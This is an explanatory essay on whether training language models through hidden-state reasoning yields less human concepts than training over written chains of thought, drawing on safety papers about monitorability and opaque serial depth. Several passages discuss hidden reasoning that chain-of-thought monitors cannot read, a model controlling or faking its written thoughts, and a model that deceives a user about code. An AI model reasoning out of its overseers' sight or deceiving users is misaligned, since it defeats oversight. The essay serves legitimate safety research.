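# Does reinforcement learning through hidden states produce less human concepts than reinforcement learning over written reasoning?

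## Reasoning in words and reasoning in hidden vectors

Reasoning models are large language models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. In most models now in use, the steps are readable text. In latent reasoning, which some researchers call neuralese, the steps are vectors, long lists of numbers that pass from one stage of the computation to the next without becoming words. Developers can improve either kind of model with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. Some AI safety researchers argue that reinforcement learning over written text keeps a model close to human ways of thinking, while reinforcement learning that adjusts the hidden vectors directly may produce concepts that people do not have. If so, the model's internals would be harder to understand. Others think the difference is small, or that reinforcement learning over written text produces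 the less human concepts.

### How a model gets from one word to the next

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector that stands for that token. In the example from Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, ten tokens of input become ten embeddings. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the previous layer, mixes in information from earlier positions in the text (a step called attention), and computes a new vector for every position. The vectors the model computes along the way are called activations. The last hidden state is the final layer's activation at the latest position, and the model uses it to predict the next token.

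To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this as softmax(W·h), where h is the last hidden state and W is the matrix. The model then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for "so", 0.3 for "but" and 0.1 for all other tokens combined, and the model picks "but". It adds "but" to the end of the text and starts the computation again from the bottom layer. The next input does not record that "so" was twice as likely.

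Developers first set the model's parameters, including W, by pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text, and at each position they adjust the parameters slightly to make the token that came next more probable. Backpropagation works out these adjustments by going backwards through the layers from the error at the output, computing how a small change in each parameter would affect that error (the gradient). Since people wrote nearly all of the text, the model acquires a pretraining prior, meaning their habits of language and, to some degree, of thought.

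### What a written chain of thought does

A fixed stack of layers can perform only a limited number of operations in a row. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that activations travel only upwards through the layers, so a later position in the text can use an earlier position's result only in layers above the one where that result appeared. In one example, a man takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The model identifies this as a river bank around the sixth block of layers in the paper's illustration, so the first five blocks do not have that result at later tokens. When a user asked whether the man would find a cash machine at this bank, a Google model from 2025 answered that he very likely would.

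Writing gets around the limit because each token that comes out of the model's top layer goes back in at the bottom. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out in tokens before it answers. To multiply 17 by 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340, then that 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. It doesn't have to redo either product when it adds them, because both are already in the text. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares the chain to the working that a person jots down during a hard calculation.

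Reinforcement learning makes these chains much better. Developers choose problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, each with its own chain of thought, and a checking program gives a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy gradient rule then raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts that earned reward. In a common version, each attempt changes the parameters in proportion to (R − R̄) × ∇ log p, where R is its reward, R̄ is the average reward of the group, and ∇ log p is the direction in parameter space that makes the attempt more probable. Nobody has to mark the individual steps or write a worked solution. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company got the first results that gave it confidence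 in scaling up the training of reasoning models in mid-2023. In this training, pretrained models "form their own chains of thought".

Apart from its effect on readability, sampling limits how this kind of training can change the reasoning. A small change to the hidden state either leaves the sampled token the same or replaces it with a different one, so the gradient can't pass through the draw. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, conclude that in current models the gradient never crosses from the input of one pass through the layers to the output of the previous pass. It starts at the sampled token and goes back through the computation that produced it. The reward can therefore make a written step more or less likely, but it can't gradually change the step into something that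 is no longer a word.

### Designs that skip the word

Continuous thought is the most direct alternative. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues built at Meta, the model feeds its last hidden state back as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. Special tokens mark the start and end of this latent mode. Training starts with GPT-2, a small older model, on problems with written solutions. In the first stage, one or more vectors replace the first written step. In the second, they replace the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. The training error counts only the remaining text, so the vectors don't have to restate the steps they replaced. Because the chain of vectors involves no random sampling, the gradient can pass through it. This is backpropagation through latent states, which means computing how a small change in each hidden vector would change the result and adjusting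 the model accordingly. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes Coconut alongside CODI, a related method that stays closer to text because its training pulls the hidden states towards those of a teacher that reasons in words. In *Full-bandwidth transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) keep the token and feed the previous hidden state back beside it. The model still produces text, but it also carries a second, unreadable stream, and the gradient from later passes flows back into earlier ones.

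A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, repeats some of its layers before it writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers take in the text, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers produce the next token. The model has only eight layers, but running the middle block 32 times gives it an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. In every round the block receives the input again, along with the state from the previous round, and during training the gradient goes back through only the last eight rounds. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) explains that Coconut adds computation along the sequence, one vector after another, whereas a looped model adds it in depth. A looped model can therefore still write an ordinary chain of thought,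 with more hidden computation behind each word. Of the four designs, this is the only one that has reportedly reached a leading commercial model. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI used it for a portion of Astra. Pachocki replied, in a statement quoted by Hashim, that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

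Other researchers feed the model a mixture of token embeddings. In the example above, the next input would be 0.6 times the embedding of "so" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "but", plus small amounts of other words' embeddings, so the alternatives would carry over to the next step. Sheffield and colleagues do not count this mixture as language, even though it is made from familiar words, because such sums did not occur in pretraining and correspond to nothing in ordinary text. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) skip scoring the vocabulary while the model reasons. Instead, a small projector maps each hidden state directly into the embedding space, which also saves computation. They tested this on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

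The last family keeps tokens but invents new ones with no prior meaning. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, reserve a set of such tokens and begin by putting random strings of them between a written chain of thought and the answer. During this warm-up the invented tokens can draw on the written reasoning but the answer cannot; it has access only to the question and the invented tokens. Whatever the answer needs from the reasoning has to pass through the code, and so the code acquires content. The model next learns to generate the strings without the written chain in front of it, and reinforcement learning then rewards the strings that lead to good answers. (An older and simpler relative is the pause token, one fixed symbol that developers insert several times before the answer. It buys the model extra computation, but since it is always the same symbol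 the choice of it conveys nothing.)

Opaque serial depth allows a comparison across most of these designs. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it as the longest chain of computation steps that a model can take without passing through readable text. For a model that reasons in words, it is the depth of a single pass through the layers, however long the chain of thought is. For Coconut, it is that depth multiplied by the number of continuous thoughts, and for a looped transformer, it grows with the number of rounds.

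### How much a vector can hold

The usual argument for reasoning in hidden vectors is that a word carries much less information than a vector can. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most 17.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 200,000. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, about 3,700 times as much. Geiping and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and hidden vectors of 5,280 numbers. Each of its tokens carries at most 16 bits, while each vector can hold up to 84,480 bits in a sixteen-bit format.

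These figures are upper limits and do not measure how much a model uses. A token that was 90 per cent certain in advance conveys about 0.15 bits, and much written reasoning consists of such tokens. Vectors also fall short of their limit, probably by far more. The layers that receive a vector do not respond differently to each possible bit pattern, and changing the last digit of one number will usually make no difference to anything that follows. It is also fair to compare a whole chain of tokens with a single vector, and a chain of 4,000 tokens has a limit of about 70,000 bits, slightly more than the vector of 4,096 numbers. Most importantly, capacity does not determine whether the content is familiar, since a vector with room for 65,536 bits may represent only an ordinary number such as 340.

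### New notation and new concepts

The claim that reinforcement learning through hidden states produces concepts that are less human is about a model's ontology, the set of concepts into which it divides the world. An unreadable vector is weak evidence for this claim, because a vector can be unreadable for other reasons.

An unfamiliar token or vector in a model's reasoning may simply be new notation for a familiar concept. If an invented token appears wherever a person would write "now try the even numbers", the reader only needs a definition. Some continuous thoughts seem to work this way. When Hao and colleagues decoded one from a word problem, they got intermediate values of the calculation. A new concept, by contrast, is a distinction that the model uses and for which humans have no word or idea. People may still be able to learn it. Before Georg Cantor's work in the 1870s, mathematicians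 did not separate countable from uncountable infinities, and students now learn the difference in a lecture or two. But one can also imagine a concept that humans could not grasp, such as a category whose boundary depends on ten thousand measurements at once and has no shorter description. A person with a computer could check whether a given case belongs to the category and still not understand what the category is.

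Whether a chain of thought is readable does not establish whether its concepts are human, either. Physicists use the ordinary word "spin" for a property that no spinning top has, and a model could in principle use plain English words in a way that no English speaker would recognise. Conversely, a chain of thought that training has garbled may still represent ordinary reasoning steps.

White-box interpretability means trying to explain a model from its weights (the parameters that training sets) and activations rather than from its behavior. A current example is Anthropic's J-lens, a technique for examining patterns in the inner computations of the company's Claude models (Bergmann, 2026, *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*).

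The question is whether reinforcement learning through hidden states moves a model's concepts further from human ones than reinforcement learning over written tokens does, given the same starting model. With hidden states, the model would still sample an answer and receive a reward for it, but the gradient would run from the answer back through every hidden vector that led to it. Sheffield and colleagues worry that the vectors would then drift away from any meaning people could understand. Comparing the looped model from Geiping and colleagues with another model wouldn't meet the condition of a shared starting model. They trained it from scratch, so its concepts could differ for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning. Hao and colleagues started both Coconut and the word-based model they compared it to from GPT-2, but they trained both on written solutions without reinforcement learning.

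Going from written tokens to hidden vectors changes both the medium of the reasoning and the training rule, and either could affect the concepts. Ramji and colleagues change only the medium. Their model reasons in invented tokens, but it still samples each one, and the policy gradient works just as it does on English.

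## The case that hidden-state training finds less human concepts

Sheffield and colleagues make most of the case that training through hidden states leads a model away from human concepts. They start from an idea in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, about why people can understand a chain of thought at all. Put together, the argument has five steps:

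1. Tokens mean roughly the same to a language model as they do to people, because the model learned them by predicting text that people wrote.
2. Reinforcement learning over tokens chooses among samples from the model, and those samples come from a distribution descended from human text.
3. Backpropagation through a hidden state changes the state in whatever direction improves the result, and nothing ties the change to a human meaning.
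4. Training through hidden states therefore reaches new concepts sooner than training over tokens does.
5. A model that relies on such concepts is harder to interpret from the inside.

The claim about what tokens mean comes from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, and the contrast between sampling and backpropagation comes from Sheffield and colleagues. In a separate appendix about monitoring, Sheffield and colleagues predict that models capable of long hidden reasoning will probably learn to reason "in less human ways", such as following several threads of thought at once and relying heavily on "richer non-human concepts". They expect both to make the models' internals harder to interpret. The appendix links these ways of reasoning to hidden reasoning in general and doesn't mention gradients, so the claim that gradients in particular bring new concepts sooner combines two parts of the paper that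 Sheffield and colleagues don't explicitly connect.

### Why a model's words mean what people's words mean

A model can predict human text well only if it uses words roughly as people do. For example, a model that confused "closed" with "open" would give too little probability to "ferry" after "The bridge was closed, so they took the", and pretraining would correct it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the result of many such corrections a natural language prior. When the model later writes a chain of thought, the meanings it learned in pretraining are the only ones it has for its tokens, so "therefore" and "340" should mean what a reader takes them to mean.

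One proposal has two criteria for deciding whether people can understand an intermediate step. The first is that training optimised the step directly, either to imitate human writing or to look good to human judges. The second is that any other incentives were weak. An incentive that pushes against ordinary language is worse than one unrelated to language.

By these criteria they rank six kinds of step. The chain of thought of a model that has had only pretraining and some training to follow instructions ranks first. The successive drafts of a text diffusion model, which writes a whole passage at once and then revises it, rank second. The chain of thought of a reasoning model is third, because reinforcement learning has also shaped it to be useful. Mixtures of tokens come next, then continuous thoughts, and ordinary activations are last because no part of training requires them to resemble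 language. They think continuous thoughts would remain interpretable if the vectors were simply the embeddings of ordinary tokens, but probably would not if training had shaped the vectors only to solve hard problems.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the prior does not guarantee human concepts. People write about the results of experiments, and those results depend on physics as well as on what the writers understood. A model could in principle use human text to infer something about physical law that no human knows yet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such effects to be small enough to neglect. Still, a model could learn a concept that humans lack before any reinforcement learning.

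### Choosing among samples and following a gradient

Suppose a property of numbers would help solve a class of problems, but people have no word for it. A model that reasons in English could adopt an existing word, such as "river", as its private name for the property. But reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. The model would first have to write "river" where it makes no sense, and the rest of its computation would then have to treat the word as information about numbers, which pretraining did not teach it to do. Nearly all such accidents would disrupt the model's reasoning and lower its reward. The attempts that succeed will mostly use words in the normal way, and the policy gradient makes those attempts more probable.

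In Sheffield and colleagues' words, the search "primarily happens within a distribution descended from pre-training". They say the same of evolutionary algorithms, which also try out variants and keep the successful ones. They accept that a model could in principle reason in fluent English with the meanings swapped, so that "good" meant "bad". But a sophisticated code of this kind would need consistent swaps across the whole language, and they think it would be hard for a model to stumble upon one.

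Unlike written tokens, a hidden vector can change its meaning gradually, without depending on such accidents. If a continuous thought represents the number 340 halfway through a multiplication, backpropagation can shift the vector slightly in whatever direction makes the right answer more likely. The same update adjusts the part of the model that receives the vector, so the parts that produce and use it can develop a code together. The vector might come to include how reliable the 340 is, a piece of the next step, or some useful quantity that has no name. Because the reward depends only on the answer, the vector can stop representing 340 without lowering the reward, as long as the answers get better.

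Sheffield and colleagues have the same worry about any training method that treats a step as continuous and looks for small local changes that make the step more useful to the layer in front of it.

### From useful vectors to new concepts

The argument is that hidden-state training would reach new concepts sooner, though reinforcement learning over tokens might eventually reach the same ones. It also assumes that there are useful concepts people have no words for. If human concepts were already the best ones for mathematics and programming, training would not reward a model for using others.

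*Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states this assumption openly. It suggests that many useful thoughts may be impossible to express in natural language, and that a model's hidden state already carries such thoughts within a single pass through the layers. The post is right to be tentative, because it is hard to give an example of a thought that nobody can express.

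There is better evidence that English is an inefficient language for a model to reason in. The model in *Thinking Without Words*, which reasons in invented tokens, matched written reasoning on a mathematics test and two other benchmarks while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. But the invented tokens may only be a shorter notation for the same ideas, like shorthand. The model also samples these tokens, so it became more efficient without any gradient passing through them.

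If new concepts appear, they would make a model harder to interpret. To interpret an activation, a researcher usually guesses what it corresponds to in the input or the task, such as the French language or the number 340. She can test that guess because she already has the concept. If the activation represents a distinction that nobody has drawn before, she has to discover the distinction before she can test anything. If one vector carries several lines of reasoning, she also has to separate them.

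### Redwood's conditions for a step rooted in language

Sheffield and colleagues turn their reasoning into a test that a company can apply before training a model, using only the model's design and training plan. They call a step in a computation "natural-language-rooted" if it meets certain conditions, and treat everything between two such steps as opaque.

The step must begin as an imitation of material that people can understand. They allow code, images and audio as well as text. This condition rules out channels that never had a human meaning. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google, revises a draft in words while a set of continuous vectors runs alongside it. The vectors fail the condition because pretraining never gave them a clear correspondence to anything people read or see. (Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at Google DeepMind can often work out what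 the vectors encode.)

The developers must also not expand the step's output space. The model may use only the tokens it learned in pretraining and a few markers with a fixed meaning, such as an end-of-text marker. The invented tokens in *Thinking Without Words* don't meet this condition, because they got no meaning from human text. Mixtures of tokens don't meet it either, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues count them as interpretable because they still consist of tokens and the training is unchanged.

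A further condition prohibits changing the model so that it treats its tokens as a different kind of data. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's activations in text and can turn the description back into activations. A developer could use it to convert the final activations of each pass into a long block of English, then convert the English back into activations and feed these into the next pass. Only text would then go from one pass to the next. But if the blocks were long enough to reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, the model would in effect be passing itself the activations, and reinforcement learning on the whole system could turn the English into an arbitrary encoding in which the words' ordinary meanings no longer mattered.

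Finally, training must not send gradients through the step. Sheffield and colleagues think their other conditions probably imply this one, but they state it separately because they think backpropagation is especially likely to make a step unreadable. The condition would matter for a model that reasoned by drawing pictures. People understand pictures, but pictures already consist of continuous values, so a developer could backpropagate through them without inventing a new format. A patch that looked like part of a triangle might then come to carry information unrelated to triangles.

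A footnote qualifies this last condition. In every ordinary language model, gradients flow through the middle layers from later positions in the text to earlier ones. Sheffield and colleagues still count the model's written output as rooted in language, because pretraining pulls it towards human text at the same time. They would even accept the text of a full-bandwidth transformer whose hidden stream received gradients during pretraining, though they would count the hidden stream itself as opaque. They worry about gradients that shape a step after the pull towards human text has stopped, as happens in reinforcement learning.

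The conditions in Redwood's test concern where a step comes from, not how it reads. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger has proposed a test of the finished text. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes his definition of a model that relies primarily on text: any long computation must pass through categories that mostly correspond to words or pieces of words, and the result must make sense to at least some human speakers. If reinforcement learning turned a chain of thought into gibberish, the chain would still pass Redwood's test but would fail Roger's.

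### Having to put every step into words

Another argument for written reasoning doesn't depend on gradients. In a model that reasons in words, only tokens carry information from the top layers back to the bottom ones. A concept that has no word can still be useful within a forward pass, but the bottom layers can't use it in later passes unless the model finds a way to describe it. The model therefore benefits from using concepts that are easy to express and from keeping the machinery that puts them into words, which is part of the work interpretability researchers would otherwise have to do.

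A commenter on *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* compares written tokens to checkpoints where the model's internal state has to be understandable to humans. Without them, the commenter argues, the whole computation could remain too tangled for humans to understand. A latent reasoner still has to answer users in words, but it only has to translate its conclusions. If a model like Coconut reasoned for a thousand steps, it would need no words until it began its answer, whereas a model that writes its reasoning would produce a token at every step.

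How much this helps depends on how much of the reasoning passes through the tokens. The same commenter says that 99 per cent of the reasoning happens between the layers and is never written down. That figure is a guess, but the pressure to stay translatable presumably weakens with distance from the output.

Even a readable step may not explain how the model reached it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a text diffusion model whose first draft reads "The answer is 8" and whose next draft reads "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the answer changed, but not why. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that diffusion models will reason less legibly than models that write one token at a time. They would be concerned about a model that produced 10,000 tokens in each pass, but not about one that produced a sentence. They also mention the opposing argument that a model that can pass on only one token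 at a time has an incentive to pack as much information as possible into each token, which could encourage a private code. They are unsure which effect is stronger.

### What the proponents concede

Sheffield and colleagues say the reasoning is likely to be less human, but they give no probability. They report no experiment in which backpropagation through hidden states produced a new concept. They mention non-human concepts only in part of a sentence in their appendix.

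Their largest concession is that ordinary reinforcement learning may garble written reasoning. They deliberately count a chain of thought as rooted in language even if it becomes unreadable during training, because nobody knows beforehand how the chain will turn out. They suggest that if models shift into "alien languages", the cause might be random drift or fairly mild pressure from training, in which case a little training towards plain English could be enough to stop it. They are wary of requiring this, since a cleaned-up chain may be a less accurate record of the computation. But they suspect that developers will find it easier to keep a chain readable and accurate if the model can do little reasoning outside it.

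Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged in March 2026 that reinforcement learning had so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining had, but that a large increase in reinforcement learning could make the chain less interpretable. That possibility weakens the claim that training over tokens searches close to human text. Each round of training changes the distribution from which the model samples in the next round, so after enough rounds the samples might no longer much resemble the human text that pretraining started from.

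Sheffield and colleagues are also unsure how much depends on backpropagation. They decide that a simpler definition, which would accept any step that no gradient passes through, would not be enough. One reason is that future training methods may update a model in ways that nobody calls backpropagation. They also don't know whether designs like Coconut would lose their advantages without backpropagation. If such designs worked just as well with sampled rewards alone, forbidding gradients would not remove the incentive to build them.

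Most of the public debate about latent reasoning is not about concepts. Both groups build on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take from it the intuition that models must think out loud to do hard tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on the Redwood paper, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, co-wrote the joint paper. When reports appeared that OpenAI's Astra loops some of its layers, Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily deepen the hidden computation. Kokotajlo warned that other companies might go further than OpenAI (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*). Both were concerned with how much of a model's reasoning people would be unable to read,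 which would be a problem even if every concept in it were human.

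## The case that the difference is small or runs the other way

Some critics of this argument think Sheffield and colleagues overestimate how close training over written text keeps a model to human thought, and others think they overestimate how far hidden reasoning would move away from it. These objections come mostly from blog posts and forum discussions about latent reasoning, and few mention concepts directly. Several of the people who raise them still don't want companies to build models that reason in hidden vectors, because nobody could read the reasoning.

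### Hidden vectors in ordinary models

A model that reasons in words still does most of its computing between one word and the next. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 LessWrong post, the openly available model Qwen3-235B has 94 layers of five operations each, so it performs 470 operations in a row before it picks a token. All the intermediate results are vectors. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* argues that, in an important sense, models already communicate with themselves in neuralese from each layer to the next.

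Ordinary reinforcement learning also sends gradients through these hidden vectors. It adjusts all 94 layers to make a rewarded token more likely, and the vector at layer 50 doesn't have to correspond to an English word. If gradients through hidden vectors produce concepts that people lack, they could do so in any reasoning model now in use. This weakens the contrast between sampling and backpropagation, because both kinds of training use backpropagation within each pass.

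The remaining difference is how many operations a model performs before it has to produce a word. Qwen3-235B performs 470, while a model of the same depth that reasoned in ten continuous thoughts would perform 4,700. Whether that matters depends on how many operations a model needs to build and use an unfamiliar concept, which nobody knows.

*Reflections on Neuralese*, a post about Coconut, argues that a series of continuous thoughts amounts to one extended pass through the layers, because no thought becomes a word before it re-enters the model. Each thought should then be about as hard to translate as any vector from the middle of an ordinary model. On this view, hidden reasoning would give interpretability researchers more of a problem they already have, which casts doubt on the last step of the original argument. The author is not reassured, because nobody can reliably translate the vectors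 in ordinary models either. The embeddings of real tokens are also spread very thinly through the space of possible vectors, so a useful concept may lie far from any word.

### How much happens between words

People at OpenAI defended Astra's loops by saying that its hidden computation was still not very deep. The commentator thebes, whom *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites, argued that a 32-layer model that runs its layers twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs them once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gave the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs the same 22 layers twice and so is in effect a 44-layer model without the extra parameters.

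These writers are discussing monitoring, but their point also applies to concepts. It implies that a model drifts from human thought when it computes for a long time without writing, whether or not it was trained through a recurrent hidden state. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that models which reason substantially without a chain of thought might drift further from human patterns of thought, because text in the pretraining prior no longer constrains their reasoning. The paper doesn't limit this worry to any one architecture, so it would also apply to an ordinary model whose developers kept adding layers.

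Ordinary models may already be deep enough to form unfamiliar concepts. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has asked experts in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what networks of simple operations can compute, whether limiting a network's depth limits what it can do. They have so far agreed that the limit must be very low to achieve much, and Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". He was warning about looped models that write a word only occasionally, but if depths in the hundreds constrain so little, a model that reasons in words also has a good deal of room for such concepts.

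*Categorical taboos* argues for defining neuralese by whether the model's recurrent loop passes through vectors, whatever the number of steps, because nobody has agreed on a maximum depth and companies don't publish how many layers their leading models have. The post compares this with the taboo on nuclear weapons, which covers even those weaker than the largest conventional bombs because there would be no obvious place to stop once countries used some. These are good reasons to prefer one rule over another, but they don't establish that loops produce stranger concepts than layers do.

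Loops may matter indirectly, because they make depth easier to add. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* finds no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary one of equal depth. But a developer can train a looped model with few rounds and then run it with many, whereas adding layers makes pretraining slower and more expensive. The paper therefore argues that if anyone builds a model that performs 10,000 hidden operations in a row, that model is much more likely to be looped.

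### New words for new concepts

A participant in a LessWrong discussion of reasoning models argued that models keep to English only because reinforcement learning is still weak. A model can use tokens in vastly many ways, and a reward for right answers doesn't favor English, so the participant thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way looked like a person thinking aloud. The participant guessed that if people lived on an island for 10,000 years in a society devoted entirely to chess, their language would change quite a bit, and expected reinforcement learning that "really worked" to do the same to a model's language in many fields. Sheffield and colleagues, by contrast, think that a model reasoning in English is unlikely to find a useful private meaning for a word by chance.

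Someone else doubted that a new language would help, because people don't seem to reason better in Esperanto or Python than in English. They argued that if a much better language for thinking were possible, people would probably have created it by now. The first participant conceded that a whole new grammar might not appear, but expected new words "as handles for new concepts".

A model could introduce such a word without a lucky accident. Mathematicians coin terms by writing a definition in ordinary language and then using the term, and a model could do the same in its chain of thought. If the definition helped, attempts containing it would earn more reward and become more probable. This is a reason to doubt the premise that reinforcement learning over tokens stays close to human text, since each step would be a likely thing to write given the one before, but the result could be a concept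 no human had. Readers could learn the concept too as long as the model kept writing the definition, but the reward would not require the model to do so once the word alone was enough.

Even if training over tokens produces new concepts, it may attach them to words that people can ask the model to explain. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes a method that adds a new word to a model's vocabulary, trains it to stand for a concept found in data, and asks the model to describe the word in English. The researchers then replace the word with the description and check whether the description has the same effect on the model.

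Strange writing on its own is weak support for this objection. Some reasoning models write illegible chains of thought, but a writer in the LessWrong thread *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that OpenAI's o3 learned phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" because they were more expressive than English. If they were, the repeated word would be hard to explain. The writer thinks o3's language drifted because nothing encouraged it to stay humanlike.

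Models that reason in ordinary tokens could also develop new concepts through continual learning, meaning training that continues while a model is in use. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes a loop in which models invent something, learn it, and use it to invent something else. Human mathematics grew in a similar way, and someone who knew only the mathematics of 1600 could not follow a modern paper even if every word were in the dictionary. Models that repeated this loop quickly could develop their own concepts and languages, and the commenter thinks that neither their chains of thought nor their activations would then make sense to people. Such models would have learned many of their words from text that models wrote, so those words might no longer mean what they mean to people. Another commenter disputed the claim about activations,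 citing a study that decoded encoded reasoning from a model's internals.

### Reasons for hidden reasoning to stay near language

Latent reasoners usually begin as language models, and they may not move far from where they start. The AI safety researcher James Chua has argued that natural language is a fairly strong local optimum for models to think in. A local optimum is a method that any small change makes worse, even if a very different method would be better. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) similarly predicts that a model would need significant optimization pressure to escape from natural language into purely latent reasoning.

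*13 Arguments* explains why the pull toward language might be strong. Almost all the reasoning in pretraining text is in words, and models have no comparable collection of continuous thoughts from which to learn to reason in vectors. Models also have to produce essays, emails and code, so a model whose internal concepts were far from language would have to translate them whenever it wrote something. Keeping its concepts close to language would avoid that work, but the model would also gain less from leaving its thoughts unwritten.

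This is an argument against the claim that hidden-state training reaches new concepts sooner, but its strength depends on the size of the costs, which would be small for a model that wrote only short answers. The cost of retraining is also a better reason to expect that a company won't switch to latent reasoning than that a model will keep human concepts after the switch. *13 Arguments* leaves open which concepts training would eventually produce, since that depends on how well human concepts already work for thinking.

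Coconut also learns from human reasoning, because its training starts with solutions written by people and gradually replaces them with vectors. Hao and colleagues regretted that the method needed these solutions, but one LessWrong writer, in an early post about Coconut, counted this as an advantage because they thought the solutions might bias the model against completely alien styles of reasoning. That would give reinforcement learning a more human starting point, though the vectors could still change later.

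A researcher who worked on the looped model from Geiping and colleagues suggested in a LessWrong comment that training a looped model with a varying number of rounds could keep its thinking closer to natural language, and so to concepts that people can interpret. Such a model may have to produce a token after four rounds on one occasion and after thirty on another, so the final layers must be able to turn its state into a sensible word after almost any round. If this is right, the training ties hidden states to human meanings, contrary to the claim that nothing does.

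The tie is loose, however, because a state only has to yield one plausible next word, and a vector of several thousand numbers has room for much else. Another person who had studied the model agreed that looping might help interpretability, but considered single words much worse for monitoring than a more or less coherent chain of thought. They expected a looped model to be easier to interpret than an ordinary model of equal depth, but harder than one with the same number of parameters. The argument also doesn't cover Coconut, which can produce a series of vectors that don't each have to yield a next word.

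### A whole thought in one vector

Some writers accept that hidden reasoning would look unfamiliar but think it could still be easier to interpret. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* points out that a written chain of thought can misrepresent the model's reasoning. The same weights produce the chain and the final answer, so training a model to answer in a certain way also changes how it writes its thoughts. Continuous thoughts look very different from answers, which might protect them from this effect. And if one vector replaces a whole sentence, researchers could interpret that vector by itself instead of working out how a dozen garbled tokens influence one another.

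*Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, a set of informal notes on interpreting models that reason in hidden states, makes a related argument that hidden thoughts are harder to fake. Many models can control what they write in a chain of thought. Claude, for instance, will think in capital letters if a user asks it to. A vector has no human-readable version for the model to alter, so the author expects a model to have less control over how an interpretability tool will read it.

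Both authors doubt their own case. The first thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that the post's main point is false. The post's weakest assumption, in this author's view, is that packing several ideas into one vector helps. A commenter questioned whether continuous thoughts compress anything, since their purpose is to avoid compressing the model's internal state into a token. The second author still leans towards thinking that latent reasoning is worse for safety. A tool this author had trained to describe continuous thoughts gave descriptions that were mostly coherent but wrong.

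These arguments challenge only the conclusion that the model would be harder to interpret, and leave open whether hidden-state training produces new concepts. They also depend on a good translator from vectors into English, and *Reflections on Neuralese* explains why one is hard to build. A translator has no examples of correctly translated vectors to learn from, so researchers working with simpler systems trained one to guess the situation that produced a message. In one experiment, an agent that could see which of two bird pictures had a star sent a vector to a second agent that could not, and the translator learned to identify the starred picture from the vector. But a model that intends to write secure code and a model that intends to deceive the user about it might both be responding to the same request, so even a translator that recovered the request perfectly would miss the difference.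 If the vector also contained a concept with no English name, a correct translation might have to be long.

### Concepts that any learner might find

The original argument uses human text as a stand-in for human thought, but some human thought may not happen in words. *13 Arguments* quotes Albert Einstein's report that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought". He described working with signs and images, which he connected to logical concepts and only later put into words. The post cites his report as a reason to expect models to move to latent reasoning, but the report also weakens the assumption that models will stop using human concepts if they stop reasoning in words. However, one person's account of his own mind is modest evidence, and a model's vectors need not resemble Einstein's images.

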